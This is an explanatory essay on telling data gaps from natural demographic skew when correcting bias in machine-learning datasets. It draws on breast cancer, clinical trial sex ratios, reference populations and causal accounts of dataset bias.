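# Telling data gaps from natural demographic skew when correcting dataset bias

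## Two reasons a group can be rare in a dataset

Dataset bias is a mismatch between the records that developers use to build a statistical model and the cases to which people later apply it. *Machine learning for medical imaging* (Varoquaux and Cheplygina, 2022) defines it roughly this way. In medical imaging, the mismatch can be in the scanners or diagnoses as well as in the patients. In one common form of dataset bias, a demographic group appears in the records less often than an observer would expect, and the developer has to decide whether to do anything about it.

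A group can be rare in a dataset because the collection missed people who belonged in it, or because there are few such people in the population. The records look much the same in both cases, but each needs a different correction, and a correction that suits one can do damage in the other.

### How a model learns from records

A predictive model is a formula with adjustable numbers. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, use the example of a lender that wants to predict who will repay a loan. Each past customer's record contains features (income, occupation, debts) and a label (whether the customer repaid the loan). A training program adjusts the numbers until the formula's predictions match the labels as closely as possible. Out of 1,000 records, developers might use 600 for training, 100 to choose between versions of the model, and the remaining 300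 to test the finished model on people whose records weren't used to build it.

The phrase "as closely as possible" hides an average, and the average is why the mix of people matters. With two groups, the error that training tries to reduce is

overall error = (share of group A × error on A) + (share of group B × error on B).

If group B makes up 1% of the records, a formula that gets every member of B wrong loses only one percentage point of accuracy, and a small improvement on group A can outweigh that loss. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026) describe the same effect geometrically in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*. The line that divides predicted "yes" from predicted "no" ends up where it fits the large group, and it can cut through the small group's true "yes" cases. More data of the same kind does not fix this, because each group's share stays the same.

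None of this does any harm if the two groups are alike in the ways that matter to the prediction, as they sometimes are. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) took models that already had some training and trained them further on datasets of constant size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Their chest X-ray model did equally well on old patients whether or not this further training included any. But their skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on images from that source.

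Breast cancer in men looks like a case where the groups do differ. In *Prediction models for hormone receptor status in female breast cancer*, Chatterji, Niehues and colleagues (2023) trained models on images of tumours from 1,085 women to predict whether a tumour carries receptors for the hormones oestrogen and progesterone, which guides treatment. They rated the models by the chance that a receptor-positive tumour gets a higher score than a receptor-negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the oestrogen receptor, the models reached 0.78 on a new group of women and 0.66 on men. The figure for men is uncertain (±0.14), probably because about 95% of men's tumours are positive, which left few negative ones to compare. The progesterone result is more certain, at 0.80 for women and 0.63 for men. The men's images came from seven centres, and some of the drop could come from differences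 between laboratories, although correcting for the colour of the stain made little difference. Because the models were trained only on women, the experiment also doesn't show how many men the training data would need for the models to perform as well on men as on women.

### The same disease, two datasets

Zaaijer and Groen (2026), in *Sex representation in trials relative to indication-specific disease burden in FDA-approved drugs*, cite US estimates of 310,720 invasive breast cancers a year in women and 2,790 in men. Men are therefore about 0.89% of patients, so a representative dataset of 10,000 cases would include about 89 men. A random sample of that size would contain between roughly 70 and 108 men 95% of the time. The expected number also varies by year. The American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026* (2026) estimates 321,910 new cases in women and 2,670 in men, or about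 82 men in 10,000 cases.

A dataset with 89 men and 9,911 women is very lopsided, but it accurately reflects who gets the disease. It has a natural skew, meaning an uneven mix of groups that also exists in the population the dataset is meant to describe.

Another set of 10,000 cases might contain only ten men because most of the clinics that contributed to it recruited only women. The ten men would come from the few clinics that took every patient. A woman with breast cancer would be about nine times as likely to be included as a man with the disease. This set would have a data gap, meaning that a group is rarer than it should be for the dataset's purpose because of how people collected, recorded or labelled the data. Recruitment is the most visible cause of data gaps, but there are others. For example, men whose tumours doctors never diagnosed would be missing from both sets and from the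 national estimates.

The set with ten men is invented, but it is close to real data. According to the review *Male Breast Cancer*, men made up 0.087% of the patients in 131 randomised trials of breast cancer treatments, or just under nine in 10,000, and doctors extrapolate men's treatment from trials in women. Miglietta, Pontolillo and colleagues (2024), in *Gender minorities in breast cancer*, found 112 men among the 77,409 patients in 51 late-stage trials behind current treatments, about 14 in 10,000. Only 18 of the 51 trials admitted men, which shows that this is a gap. If men had been enrolled in proportion to their share of breast cancer cases, trials of that total size would have included some 690 of them. Most of those men are absent because the entry criteria excluded them.

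Both reasons therefore apply to the set with ten men, and I think this is usually the case.

An even split would give 5,000 men. The disease accounts for the fall from 5,000 to 89, and recruitment for the fall from 89 to ten, so a correction should aim for 89. A developer who notices only that men are scarce and aims for 5,000 would also remove the skew caused by the disease itself. Both causes also appear in osteoporosis, which thins the bones, though its natural skew is milder. Men are about 18% of patients, but both of the osteoporosis trials that Zaaijer and Groen examined enrolled only women. A trial with 18% men would have closed that gap.

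Whether a shortage counts as a gap also depends on what the dataset is for. Pouplier, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of a deep learning-based AI model for breast cancer risk stratification*, tested a commercial model on 2,466 patients in Denmark. The study included only postmenopausal patients, which excluded men by design. At the US rate, a mixed group of that size would have included about 22 men. Their absence is not a gap if doctors use the tool only on postmenopausal women, but it becomes one if a hospital uses the tool on all its breast cancer patients.

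Calling a skew "natural" does not imply approval of it. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) lists historical biases and rare events among the causes of imbalance that lie in the world itself. It separates these from collection that overlooks minorities and from deliberate choices about which sources to keep. A complete file of the engineers a firm hired in 1960 would include few women. That skew is natural in the sense used here because the file matches the workforce, even though the workforce may be the product of discrimination. Suresh and Guttag point out that a model can do harm even when its makers have measured and sampled the world perfectly.

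### Share, count and prevalence

People who say that a dataset has "too few men" may be referring to share, count or prevalence. A group's share is its fraction of the records, and its count is its number of records. Prevalence, or the base rate, is the fraction of the group that has the outcome the model is meant to predict. In the tumour-image example, the outcome is a positive test for the oestrogen receptor, and Chatterji and colleagues give its prevalence among breast cancer patients as about 95% in men and 75% in women. The three can vary independently, as the expected numbers for a few versions of the example show.

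| Dataset | Count of men | Share of men | Receptor-positive men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, 10,000 cases | 89 | 0.89% | 85 (95%) |
| With the gap, 10,000 cases | 10 | 0.10% | 9 or 10 (95%) |
| Faithful, 100,000 cases | 890 | 0.89% | 845 (95%) |
| Faithful, cut to 89 women and 89 men | 89 | 50% | 85 (95%) |

A group's share of a dataset can be exactly right while its count is too low to learn from, as with the four or so receptor-negative men in the faithful set of 10,000. Collecting ten times as many records multiplies the count by ten but leaves the share unchanged. Discarding women's records until men make up half the dataset raises men's share without adding any men.

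Prevalence causes the most confusion, partly because the word has other uses. When Zaaijer and Groen write that osteoporosis has a relative female prevalence of 82%, they mean women's share of the patients. The outcome also changes with the task. In a dataset of people being screened, the outcome is cancer, and its prevalence among men is very low. In a dataset of cancer patients, everyone has cancer, so prevalence refers to the receptor.

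The distinction matters when "balancing" a dataset. Ma and colleagues treat unequal group sizes and unequal prevalence as separate mechanisms, and prove that, under certain conditions, each can make a model miss more of one group's actual positive cases than of the other's. They also study a full balance, which makes every combination of group and outcome the same size. Fully balancing the tumour images would make men half of the records, but someone who asked only for more men might not expect it to also make half of the men receptor-negative, when the true figure is about one in twenty.

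### Rebalancing, and two ways to get it wrong

Rebalancing means changing the mix of a dataset without going back to collect more people. It takes four forms, and the faithful set of 10,000 gives an idea of what each involves if the aim is an even split:

- Dropping: the developer discards 9,822 of the women's records and keeps 89 of each sex.
- Repeating: each man's record goes in about 111 times.
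- Synthesising: a second model studies the 89 men and generates some 9,800 artificial ones.
- Reweighting: the records stay as they are, and the training program counts an error on a man about 111 times as heavily as an error on a woman.

These methods can give different results even when they reach the same mix. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) compared dropping, repeating and reweighting records on two standard image collections. The choice had a large effect on accuracy for the worst-served group and almost none on average accuracy, so a developer who watched only the average would have missed it. Synthesis is more flexible than dropping or repeating records, as Ma and colleagues point out, but the artificial records inherit the generator's errors, and ten men provide very little data for training a generator.

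If a developer mistakes a data gap for a natural skew, they won't correct for having only ten men, and the model will be used on male patients even though the dataset contains almost no evidence about them. A developer who makes the opposite mistake raises the 89 men's share towards half of the dataset. This fits the model to a patient population that no clinic has, which can distort its predicted probabilities.

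The gap mistake is also hard to catch afterwards. Varoquaux and Cheplygina observe that researchers commonly test a model on a random part of the same dataset that supplied its training records. If 30% of the records are used for testing, the test for the set with the gap will include only about three men. A model could fail on all three with little effect on its overall score.

Rebalancing is a poor remedy even for a gap that a developer has correctly identified. Repeating each of the ten men nine times brings their share back to about where it should be, but the dataset still contains only ten men, and only further collection can add more. Suresh and Guttag imagine a researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women. The model improves after she finds more records of women who had heart attacks and retrains it. Her colleague, who is building a model to rate job applicants, tries the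 same thing without success. His labels are ratings by human assessors, and these ratings disfavour women, so adding more of them only repeats the pattern.

A developer may also have reason to change a mix that reflects a natural skew. *Not all biases are bad* (Pot, Kieusseyan and Prainsack, 2021) defends deliberate over-representation in some cases. One of its examples is an algorithm for skin disease, whose makers might collect extra images of darker skin because some colour contrasts are harder to see on it. That seems right, but the extra images are added because the task is harder for that group, not because the dataset has a gap. The developer should know that the resulting mix no longer reflects the patients.

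A developer facing a lopsided dataset therefore has three questions to answer, in order. The first is what to compare the dataset with. Ten men in 10,000 is a shortage against the 89 that the incidence figures predict, but not for a tool meant only for women. Without a comparison, there is no difference to explain. The second is why the difference exists, which the developer can learn from the clinics' recruitment rules but not from the ten records. The third is what a correction would change. It might raise the share of men, their number, or the prevalence of the outcome among them, and a method that changes one of these may leave the others as they were or shift them by accident.

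## Choosing what to compare a dataset with

Eight of the drug trials that Zaaijer and Groen examined tested treatments for complicated urinary tract infections. On average, 50% of the participants were women, almost the same as women's share of the US population (50.5%). But women are about 76% of the people who have these infections, so their share of the trials was about a third lower than their share of the patients.

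Both comparisons are arithmetically correct, but they use different reference distributions, meaning the mix of groups a dataset is compared with. For a drug trial, the patients are the better reference because they will take the drug. The right choice is less obvious for many other datasets, and a developer who picks the wrong reference can see a gap where there is none or miss a real one.

### Five candidates

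The general population is the easiest reference to obtain, because censuses describe it, and it suits data on matters that concern everyone. In *Are older adult research participants representative of the general population?*, Neiberg, Leng and colleagues (2026) compared the 3,671 participants in 19 studies of older people at a medical school in North Carolina with census figures for older residents of the surrounding area. People aged 75 or over were 18% of participants but 29% of residents, while Black people were 19% of participants and 14% of residents. Neiberg and colleagues want studies to represent both the entire population and the condition under study, which is possible only if the condition affects all groups equally.

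For 11 of the studies they had a second reference, the 19,895 people whom staff had screened by telephone. Among those whose race the staff had recorded, 19.4% of Black applicants and 22.3% of white applicants went on to enrol. Black people were therefore over-represented compared with the local population and slightly under-represented compared with the people who came forward. (The second finding is shakier, because about half of the applicants had no recorded race.)

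*Prevalence and proportion by age and sex of chronic health conditions* (Gronich, Saliba and Schwartz, 2024) describes an "emerging consensus" for comparing clinical trial participants with the people who have the condition being studied. The aim is to show how a treatment works in those who need it. Recent US legislation also allows companies to base their enrolment plans on this group. Censuses don't record who has gout or dementia, so Gronich and colleagues used the records of an Israeli health organisation with 4.6 million members, where men were 83% of gout patients and women about two-thirds of dementia patients.

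A predictive model also has an intended-use population, meaning the people on whom doctors or officials will use it. These people can differ a lot from patients in the country where the developers work. Zaaijer and Groen note that women account for 19% of new HIV infections in the United States and 63% in sub-Saharan Africa. A dataset with 19% women would match American patients but have less than a third of the proportion of women needed for a clinic in sub-Saharan Africa.

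Engineers who build safety-critical machines argue for comparing a dataset with the intended-use population. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), written by a group from the aerospace, rail and car industries, starts from the operating conditions a system is designed for and recommends restricting its use if those conditions aren't fully known. The group also concedes that nobody can show a sample is representative of a population whose distribution is unknown. This is a serious problem for a model not yet in use. For example, a developer can estimate the future users from a hospital's current patients, then check the estimate once the model is running.

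A dataset can also be compared with equal shares for every group, though this reference usually describes no real population. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces one version to the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, who use the phrase "user-representative sets" for datasets in which every subgroup of users has the same share, so that there is enough data to predict accurately for everyone. Equal shares also make sense in a test set when a developer wants to measure the error on men as precisely as the error on women. They make less sense as a standard for whether a clinic has recruited fairly. Breast cancer is much rarer in men than in women, for example, so a fairly recruited set of cases would still contain far fewer men.

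The last candidate is the historical record, which developers often adopt by default when they train on old files. Chasalow and Levy describe a case in which companies openly defended using it. In the 1880s, American life insurers charged Black and white customers the same price but gave Black customers only two-thirds of the benefit. They justified this with death rates from the 1870 census and other data, and argued that the difference in mortality would always exist. Activists replied that figures from just after slavery could not represent a free population's future, and that equal treatment was a right regardless of the figures. Newer mortality data could have settled the first objection, but no choice of reference answers the second, which would have held even if the insurers' forecasts had been perfect.

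### Mirroring a population or covering it

The five candidates serve two broad aims, which Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) call reflection and coverage in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*. Reflection means matching a population's proportions, while coverage means including enough of its variety, whatever the proportions. Among 140 papers that introduced new datasets at two 2021 conferences, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found far more appeals to coverage (61% of papers at one conference and 84% at the other) than to reflection (14% and 31%). Twelve papers called their datasets representative without justification.

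Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard then compared the two aims on California census records by predicting income from age, education, working hours and other details. They drew samples of 31,306 people from the training records. One type of sample mirrored the state's mix of age, sex and race. Another was meant to provide coverage, so the less people resembled anyone else in the data, the more likely they were to be selected.

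On other Californians, the model trained on the mirroring sample had an average squared error of 0.7915 (on the logarithm of income), against 0.8321 for the covering sample, about 5% more. The full training set was five times as large but gave almost the same error as the mirroring sample, 0.7912. But the covering sample reduced the disparities between the model's predictions for white people and for Native Americans, who were only 0.9% of the Californian records. When the researchers applied the models to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the covering sample gave the lower error in 41 of the 50 places, and its average advantage was 4%.

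Mirroring therefore gives the lowest average error for a model that will be used only in the population its data came from. Coverage makes the model somewhat less accurate there but helps protect its accuracy if it is used elsewhere. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard tested only one prediction task with simple models, though they found the same pattern when they trained on Massachusetts instead. They also warn that selecting unusual records helps a minority only if its members look unusual in the data. In earlier research on image collections, picking a diverse set of pictures didn't always improve the balance of men and women, because pictures of both could look much alike.

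Mirroring also becomes impractical as traits are added. Three age bands, two sexes and nine racial categories make 54 combinations. Adding education, marital status and birthplace, each with two values, would make 432, and many of them would contain almost nobody. So a developer who wants to mirror a population has to decide which traits matter.

The word "representative" hides these decisions. Chasalow and Levy find that people use it for a typical example, a miniature with the right proportions, a sample that covers every group, and data that support accurate conclusions about a wider population. One of their examples is *Middletown*, a 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana. Its authors wanted a city as representative as possible of American life, but they also preferred one with few Black and foreign-born residents, and they left the Black residents out of their results. Many readers took the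 book as a portrait of the country, though its authors had in effect compared Muncie with an America they had imagined.

The phrase "representation bias" is similarly ambiguous. According to Chasalow and Levy, it can mean that a sample's proportions differ from the true ones, or that a small group gets worse predictions even though its proportion is right. In the second case, adding records from the small group to improve its predictions makes the sample's proportions wrong.

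Survey statisticians can pursue both aims at once. Chasalow and Levy credit the statistician Jerzy Neyman, in 1934, with moving the idea of representativeness from the sample to the method of drawing it. People may have unequal chances of selection as long as the statistician knows those chances and can correct for them with weights. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard mention a US health survey that oversampled Black people, Hispanic people and young adults, then weighted the answers to match the population. Similarly, a developer who knows each group's inclusion rate (the chance that a member who belongs in the dataset ends up in it) can collect for coverage and then weight for mirroring. But those rates are rarely known for hospital files or pictures from the internet.

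### The participation-to-prevalence ratio

Once a developer has chosen the people with the condition as the reference, a simple ratio measures the mismatch:

participation-to-prevalence ratio = group's share of participants ÷ group's share of people with the disease.

"Prevalence" here means the group's share of the patients, as in Zaaijer and Groen's paper. A ratio of 1 is a perfect match. In *Twenty years of participation of racialised groups in type 2 diabetes*, Ahmed, de Souza and colleagues (2024) count a group as under-represented below 0.80 and over-represented above 1.20. Research on heart disease, such as *Underrepresentation of women in cardiovascular disease clinical Trials*, uses the same cut-offs, but they are a convention and don't mark a point at which a trial stops being informative.

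Zaaijer and Groen report shares, which can be divided to get ratios. Four of their diseases show how much these ratios depend on the choice of reference.

| Disease | Women among patients | Women among participants | Women's ratio, census as reference | Women's ratio, patients as reference | Men's ratio, patients as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary tract infection | 76% | 50% | 0.99 | 0.66 | 2.08 |
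| Plaque psoriasis | 53.8% | 30.2% | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.51 |
| Migraine | 68.5% | 84–89% | 1.66–1.76 | 1.23–1.30 | 0.35–0.51 |
| Osteoporosis | 82% | 100% | 1.98 | 1.22 | 0 |

For urinary tract infections, whether women are underrepresented depends on the reference. For psoriasis, the choice hardly matters, because the disease is almost equally common in both sexes and women are underrepresented by either standard. Zaaijer and Groen also give women's average share as 31.6% in one place, which would still leave the ratio below 0.6. They suspect that rules protecting pregnant women excluded many, since psoriasis often begins in women between the ages of 16 and 22.

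The osteoporosis row shows a weakness of the ratio. Both trials excluded men, yet women's ratio is only just above the 1.20 cut-off. A majority group's ratio can never get very high, because its share of participants cannot exceed 100%. In breast cancer, where women are about 99% of patients, a trial with no men would give women a ratio of 1.01. Anyone using the ratio should therefore calculate it for the smallest group as well.

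*Quantifying Sex Bias in Clinical Studies at Scale With Automated Data Extraction* uses a difference instead, subtracting women's share of patients from their share of participants. For osteoporosis this gives +18 percentage points for women and −18 for men, so the gap is the same size for either sex. But the difference is a poor guide to rare groups, because leaving all the men out of a breast cancer trial would change it by less than one point.

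The ratio also can't separate where a trial took place from whom it admitted there. Ahmed and colleagues calculated it for "racialised" participants, meaning everyone the investigators had not described as white, in 83 trials of diabetes drugs. The pooled ratio was 0.72 in government-funded trials and 0.36 in industry-funded ones. For trials that recruited in three or more regions without publishing numbers for each, the reference was a worldwide estimate of 88.3% racialised people. Against that figure, a trial with the industry average of 23.4% racialised participants would get a ratio of 0.27, and lowering the estimate to 80% would raise the ratio only to 0.29. The investigators may have passed over racialised patients, or the companies may have run the trials mainly in countries with white majorities. Both would be concerning, but they need different remedies.

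### What Zaaijer and Groen found overall

The four diseases come from a much larger comparison. Zaaijer and Groen started with 348 drug treatments that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 2015 and 2023. They left out medical imaging products and drugs for rare diseases, which are hard to compare reliably with patient numbers, and analysed 195 drugs for 98 diseases and conditions. They took the number of women in the decisive trials from the agency's public summaries and estimated women's share of patients from disease statistics, preferring American ones. They set aside 27 groups of participants in trials for conditions they classed as specific to one sex, which left 191 groups to compare.

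Women's share of trial participants matched their share of the patients in 43.5% of these groups. It was too high in 23% and too low in 33.5%. The fit was best in cancers that affect both sexes, where 10 of 12 trials matched, and poor in cardiovascular disease, where 8 of 11 had too few women.

Zaaijer and Groen summarise their results by saying that women's participation met or exceeded their share of the disease in 67% of cases. That figure is suited to their question about women, but it includes the migraine trials as successes even though few men took part in them. For someone asking whether the trin participants resembled the patients, 43.5% is the relevant number. Zaaijer and Groen also classified breast cancer as specific to women, so the shortage of men in its trials doesn't appear among the 191 results.

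"Matched" here means that a statistical test found no clear difference, which isn't the same as a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. The test's result depends on the size of the trial. With a reference of 50%, a trial of 1,000 people with 45% women would fail the test on its own, although its ratio is 0.9. A trial of 50 people with 38% women would pass with a ratio of 0.76. It helps to report both, because the test shows whether chance could explain a mismatch and the ratio shows how large it is.

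### New cases or people living with the disease

"The people with the condition" can still mean either the new cases over a period (incidence) or everyone who has the disease at a given time (prevalence). The demographic mix of the two differs if one demographic group lives longer with the disease.

Suppose doctors diagnose Alzheimer's disease in 60 women and 40 men every year, and the women live for another seven years on average and the men for five. At any time, about 420 women and 200 men will have the disease. Women are then 60% of new cases and 68% of living patients. A trial with 60% women matches the share of women among new cases, but has 0.89 times their share among living patients.

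These numbers are invented, but the direction of the difference is real. Zaaijer and Groen note that women make up a larger share of people living with Alzheimer's (prevalence) than of new cases (incidence), because women live longer. They chose prevalence as their reference because it describes the people who are eligible for trials and would take a new drug for longest. For acute diseases they used incidence. By the same reasoning, the dataset for a tool that doctors use once, at diagnosis, should be compared with new cases. The figure of 89 men in 10,000 breast cancers counts new cases, so it suits a model that reads images of newly diagnosed tumours.

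The comparison also depends on where the patients live. *Proportion of Women and Reporting of Outcomes by Sex in Clinical Trials* found that women were 59.0% of 39,575 participants in Alzheimer's trials, against 62.1% of patients in the United States and 68.2% in Europe. The ratios are 0.95 and 0.87, both inside the usual band. In trials of experimental drugs, women were 57.9% of participants, and the difference from both patient populations was statistically significant.

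### When the reference is wrong

Reference figures, treated as true so far, can leave people out for the same reasons as any other dataset. Patient statistics include only people whose disease a doctor has diagnosed. Zaaijer and Groen point out that women generally seek care more often than men, which can inflate their share of recorded patients. For other diseases, the statistics undercount women because doctors based the diagnostic criteria on men. Women having a heart attack are more likely than men to have symptoms other than chest pain, and a blood-test threshold derived from men can miss their heart attacks.

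This error is hard to notice. In a made-up example, a heart disease affects equal numbers of women and men, but doctors recognise it in 90% of the men and 60% of the women, so women make up 40% of recorded patients. If a trial recruits from those patients and enrols 40% women, the ratio of the two percentages is 1. Measured against everyone with the disease, half of whom are women, it is 0.8. The missed diagnoses lowered both percentages, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. Finding it requires a source that doesn't depend on routine diagnosis, such as a study that examines a random sample of the public.

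Censuses also have errors, but these matter less for judging a dataset than differences in diagnosis do. The US Census Bureau's follow-up survey estimated that the 2020 census had a net undercount of about 5% for Hispanic residents and 3% for Black residents, and a small overcount of non-Hispanic white residents. If a census misses 5% of a group that is really 20% of the population and counts everyone else correctly, the group's recorded share is 19.2%. That error is small compared with a band of 0.8 to 1.2, while differences in diagnosis can span the whole band.

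A reference can also be accurate but unsuitable for the comparison. The low share of people over 75 in the North Carolina studies is probably an example. The census figure was a share of residents aged 60 or over, but the studies accepted people from age 50, and some excluded anyone over 79. These age ranges would have caused part of the mismatch even if the staff had recruited perfectly within them.

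Whether an osteoporosis trial counts as representative can depend on where the comparison figures come from. Women are 82% of newly diagnosed patients in the United States and 62% worldwide, according to Zaaijer and Groen, while Gronich and colleagues found 88% in Israel. A trial that admits only women has a ratio of 1.22 on the American figure, 1.61 on the global one and 1.14 on the Israeli one. It would count as adequately representative on the Israeli figure.

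### Residents, road users or offenders

Researchers have argued for years about what to compare traffic stops with. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) compared stopped drivers with residents of driving age and found that police stopped Black drivers more often than white drivers in over 80% of the places studied. The paper acknowledges that these groups may differ in how much they drive and how well they obey traffic laws.

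In *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops*, Xu, Smart and colleagues dealt with the first difference by using 46 million trips recorded by mobile phones to estimate who was on Chicago's roads. NBC Chicago reported that on a road where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers accounted for about 54% of speed-camera tickets and 70% of police stops. The camera tickets roughly show who was speeding, although police also stop people for other reasons.

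In *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* (2022), Cai, Gaebler and colleagues measured speeding directly from devices that record a vehicle's speed. Across ten cities, speeding was about equally common regardless of a neighbourhood's racial make-up. After adjusting for speeding, they estimated that an area with 75% non-white residents had about 20% more speeding stops than one with 75% white residents. Without the adjustment, their model implies about a third more. The pattern varied by city, and in Houston police enforced speed limits more heavily in white areas.

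The right comparison group depends on the question. Comparing with residents shows how heavily policing falls on a community, while comparing with offenders shows whether police treat the same behaviour alike. Road users are a compromise when nobody has measured the offences.

### The reference class problem

Philosophers call a general form of this difficulty the reference class problem. One can estimate a person's chance of living to 80 from the share of similar people who did. But the same person may be a woman, a smoker, a Dane and a retired teacher, and each class has a different survival rate. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that the problem affects all the main accounts of what probability is, including those that don't define it as a frequency. Intuitively, the right class should reflect all the relevant evidence, but in *Notes to Interpretations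 of Probability*, Hájek (2023) adds that it is unclear how to tell which evidence is relevant without already relying on probabilities.

A record in a dataset belongs to many classes. A man with breast cancer, for example, is both a resident of his country and one of its breast cancer patients, and he may also be a patient at a particular hospital. About half of the country's residents are men, but fewer than 1% of its breast cancer patients are. Nothing in his record gives a reason to prefer one class over another.

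Developers can state what a dataset is for, which gives them an advantage over the philosopher. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard recommend documenting the dataset's purpose and target population, then judging it against them instead of calling it representative in general. This excludes most candidate reference classes, but it doesn't settle how narrow the class should be.

Lung cancer shows why a narrower class can be better. Zaaijer and Groen cite a study of patients with a common form of the disease in which 64.0% of women and 36.4% of men had mutations in a gene called EGFR, or 51.0% of all patients. These figures imply that women were about 53% of the patients and 66% of those with a mutation. In a trial with equal numbers of women and men, women's share would be 0.95 times their share of all patients and 0.75 times their share of patients with a mutation. If the drug works only on tumours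 with the mutation, patients with the mutation are the right reference. But each further division leaves fewer patients for estimating the shares, and eventually the reference is less reliable than the dataset it is supposed to check.

A comparison class can also be so narrow that it hides the gap. *Women are less likely to be eligible for AD trials than men* (Exalto, Syaziyah and colleagues, 2025) examined the entry criteria of Alzheimer's trials as a possible reason for the low number of women. If researchers compared each trial only with patients who met its criteria, much of that shortage could disappear from the figures, because the criteria would have removed the same women from both sides.

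## Why the data alone cannot explain a skew

The available population figures rarely describe exactly the people who belong in a dataset. If they did, any mismatch larger than chance would be a data gap. Because they don't, a mismatch may come from how the data was collected or from a real difference between the two groups, and a developer cannot tell which from the records alone.

### One equation with two unknowns

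A group's share of a dataset depends on its true share of the people who belong there and on its inclusion rate:

q_g = p_g s_g / Σ_h p_h s_h

Here q_g is group g's share of the records, p_g is its true share, and s_g is its inclusion rate. The sum runs over all groups, so the formula divides the members of g who were included by everyone who was included.

Suppose a hospital's file holds 400 records, 40 of them (10%) from one group. Perhaps 1,000 people should have been in the file, 100 of them from that group, and the hospital recorded 40% of everyone. The skew is then natural, because the group's true share is also 10%. But the same 40 records from the group and 360 from everyone else could also arise if 400 of the 1,000 people belonged to the group and the hospital recorded 10% of them and 60% of the other 600. In that case the skew is a large data gap, because the group's true share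 is 40% and each member had only one sixth of other people's chance of being recorded.

With two groups, the formula reduces to

observed odds = true odds × ratio of inclusion rates,

where the odds are the group's share divided by everyone else's. The observed odds here are 1 to 9. A true share of 25% with an inclusion ratio of one third fits them too. So does a true share of 5% with a ratio of about 2.1, in which case the group is over-represented.

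More records of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the 10% but wouldn't separate the two factors. Extra columns such as age or postcode wouldn't separate them either, because inclusion rates can differ between the groups within each age band and postcode. An analyst can assume that the rates are equal but can't confirm it from the file.

The formula is easy to solve when the inclusion rates are known. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, tested a skin-condition model on 2,500 cases from clinics around San Francisco. They kept only 20% of the eczema cases to leave room for rarer conditions, and later adjusted their results to account for this. Counting each remaining eczema case five times restores the original mix. But nobody knows what share of people with eczema never went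 to a clinic.

### Empty cells

In the extreme case, a group has no records at all. Statisticians who analyse tables of counts distinguish structural zeros, combinations that cannot occur (such as prostate cancer in someone born without a prostate), from sampling zeros, combinations that exist but are missing from the data by chance. Men with receptor-negative breast cancer could easily be a sampling zero. A representative set of 1,000 breast cancers would contain about 0.4 such cases on average, so the chance of finding none is about 64%. With 10,000 breast cancers, that chance falls to about 1%.

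A statistical model should give a structural zero a probability of exactly zero and a sampling zero a small positive probability. A developer who confuses the two when rebalancing a dataset, and fills every empty cell with synthetic records, will invent some patients who could not exist.

The distinction assumes that everyone had some chance of selection, but men had none in the two osteoporosis trials that enrolled only women. Men get osteoporosis too, so their absence isn't structural, yet a trial ten times as large with the same entry rules would still include no men. In the formula, an inclusion rate of zero gives an observed share of zero whatever the true share is. Someone who had only the trial records could reasonably conclude that men don't get osteoporosis.

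### Different causes, the same records

Groups can also differ in their outcomes or in how their disease looks, and these differences are just as ambiguous. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) study them in *No Fair Lunch* using causal diagrams, in which an arrow from one item to another means that the first influences the second. In their basic diagram for medical images, a patient's true condition influences both the image and the recorded label, and the patient's group, such as their sex or race, also influences the image. Another item, the selection node, represents whatever determines who enters the dataset. An analyst sees only relationships among the people selected, and selection can create relationships that don't exist in the wider population.

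Jones and colleagues call a dataset unbiased if the traces of a patient's group add nothing to the prediction once the model has the visible signs of disease. They describe three kinds of difference that violate this:

- Prevalence disparity: the disease is more common in one group's records than in another's.
- Presentation disparity: the same disease looks different in different groups.
- Annotation disparity: doctors or labelling programs apply different criteria to different groups, or make more mistakes with one of them.

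For each disparity they give one example that a model should learn and one that it should not. The examples are illustrations, not measurements.

| Disparity | A difference to keep | A difference to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to skin clinics changes how often biopsies find disease in each racial group |
| Presentation | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast density differs | Doctors in one region refer patients for ultrasound at a later stage of disease |
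| Annotation | Doctors consider a patient's age when diagnosing osteoporosis from a scan | A language model labels Spanish radiology reports less accurately than English ones |

Jones and colleagues say that observational data cannot distinguish the two members of each pair. In an invented example of the prevalence pair, a file has 1,000 records from group A, 100 of them with disease (10%), and 240 records from group B, 60 of them with disease (25%). One possibility is that the disease really is more common in B, as Alzheimer's is in older people, and that the file includes everyone. Another is that 1,000 people in B also needed a check and 100 of them had the disease, as in A, but B's members have trouble getting to a clinic, and those with alarming symptoms try harder. If 60 of the 100 diseased people and only 180 of the 900 healthy ones got in, the file would contain the same 240 records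 as in the first case.

If tumours look more advanced in one region, the disease may grow faster there or doctors may refer patients later. If similar scans carry different labels in two age groups, the doctors may have used age sensibly or the labelling may have been careless. Jones and Glocker (2025) make the general point in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* that, for any dataset, one can construct opposing causal explanations that fit it equally well, and a correction appropriate under one is inappropriate under the other. The Alzheimer's example seems easy only because readers already know that age raises the risk.

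A skew in real data rarely has an obvious cause. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) examines two large public collections. In one, 41% of White patients' scans and 33% of Black patients' scans had a label for fluid around the lungs. In the other, 27% and 16% did. The Black patients were several years younger on average, which could explain some of the difference. They may also have had scans for milder complaints, or the labels may have missed more of their disease.

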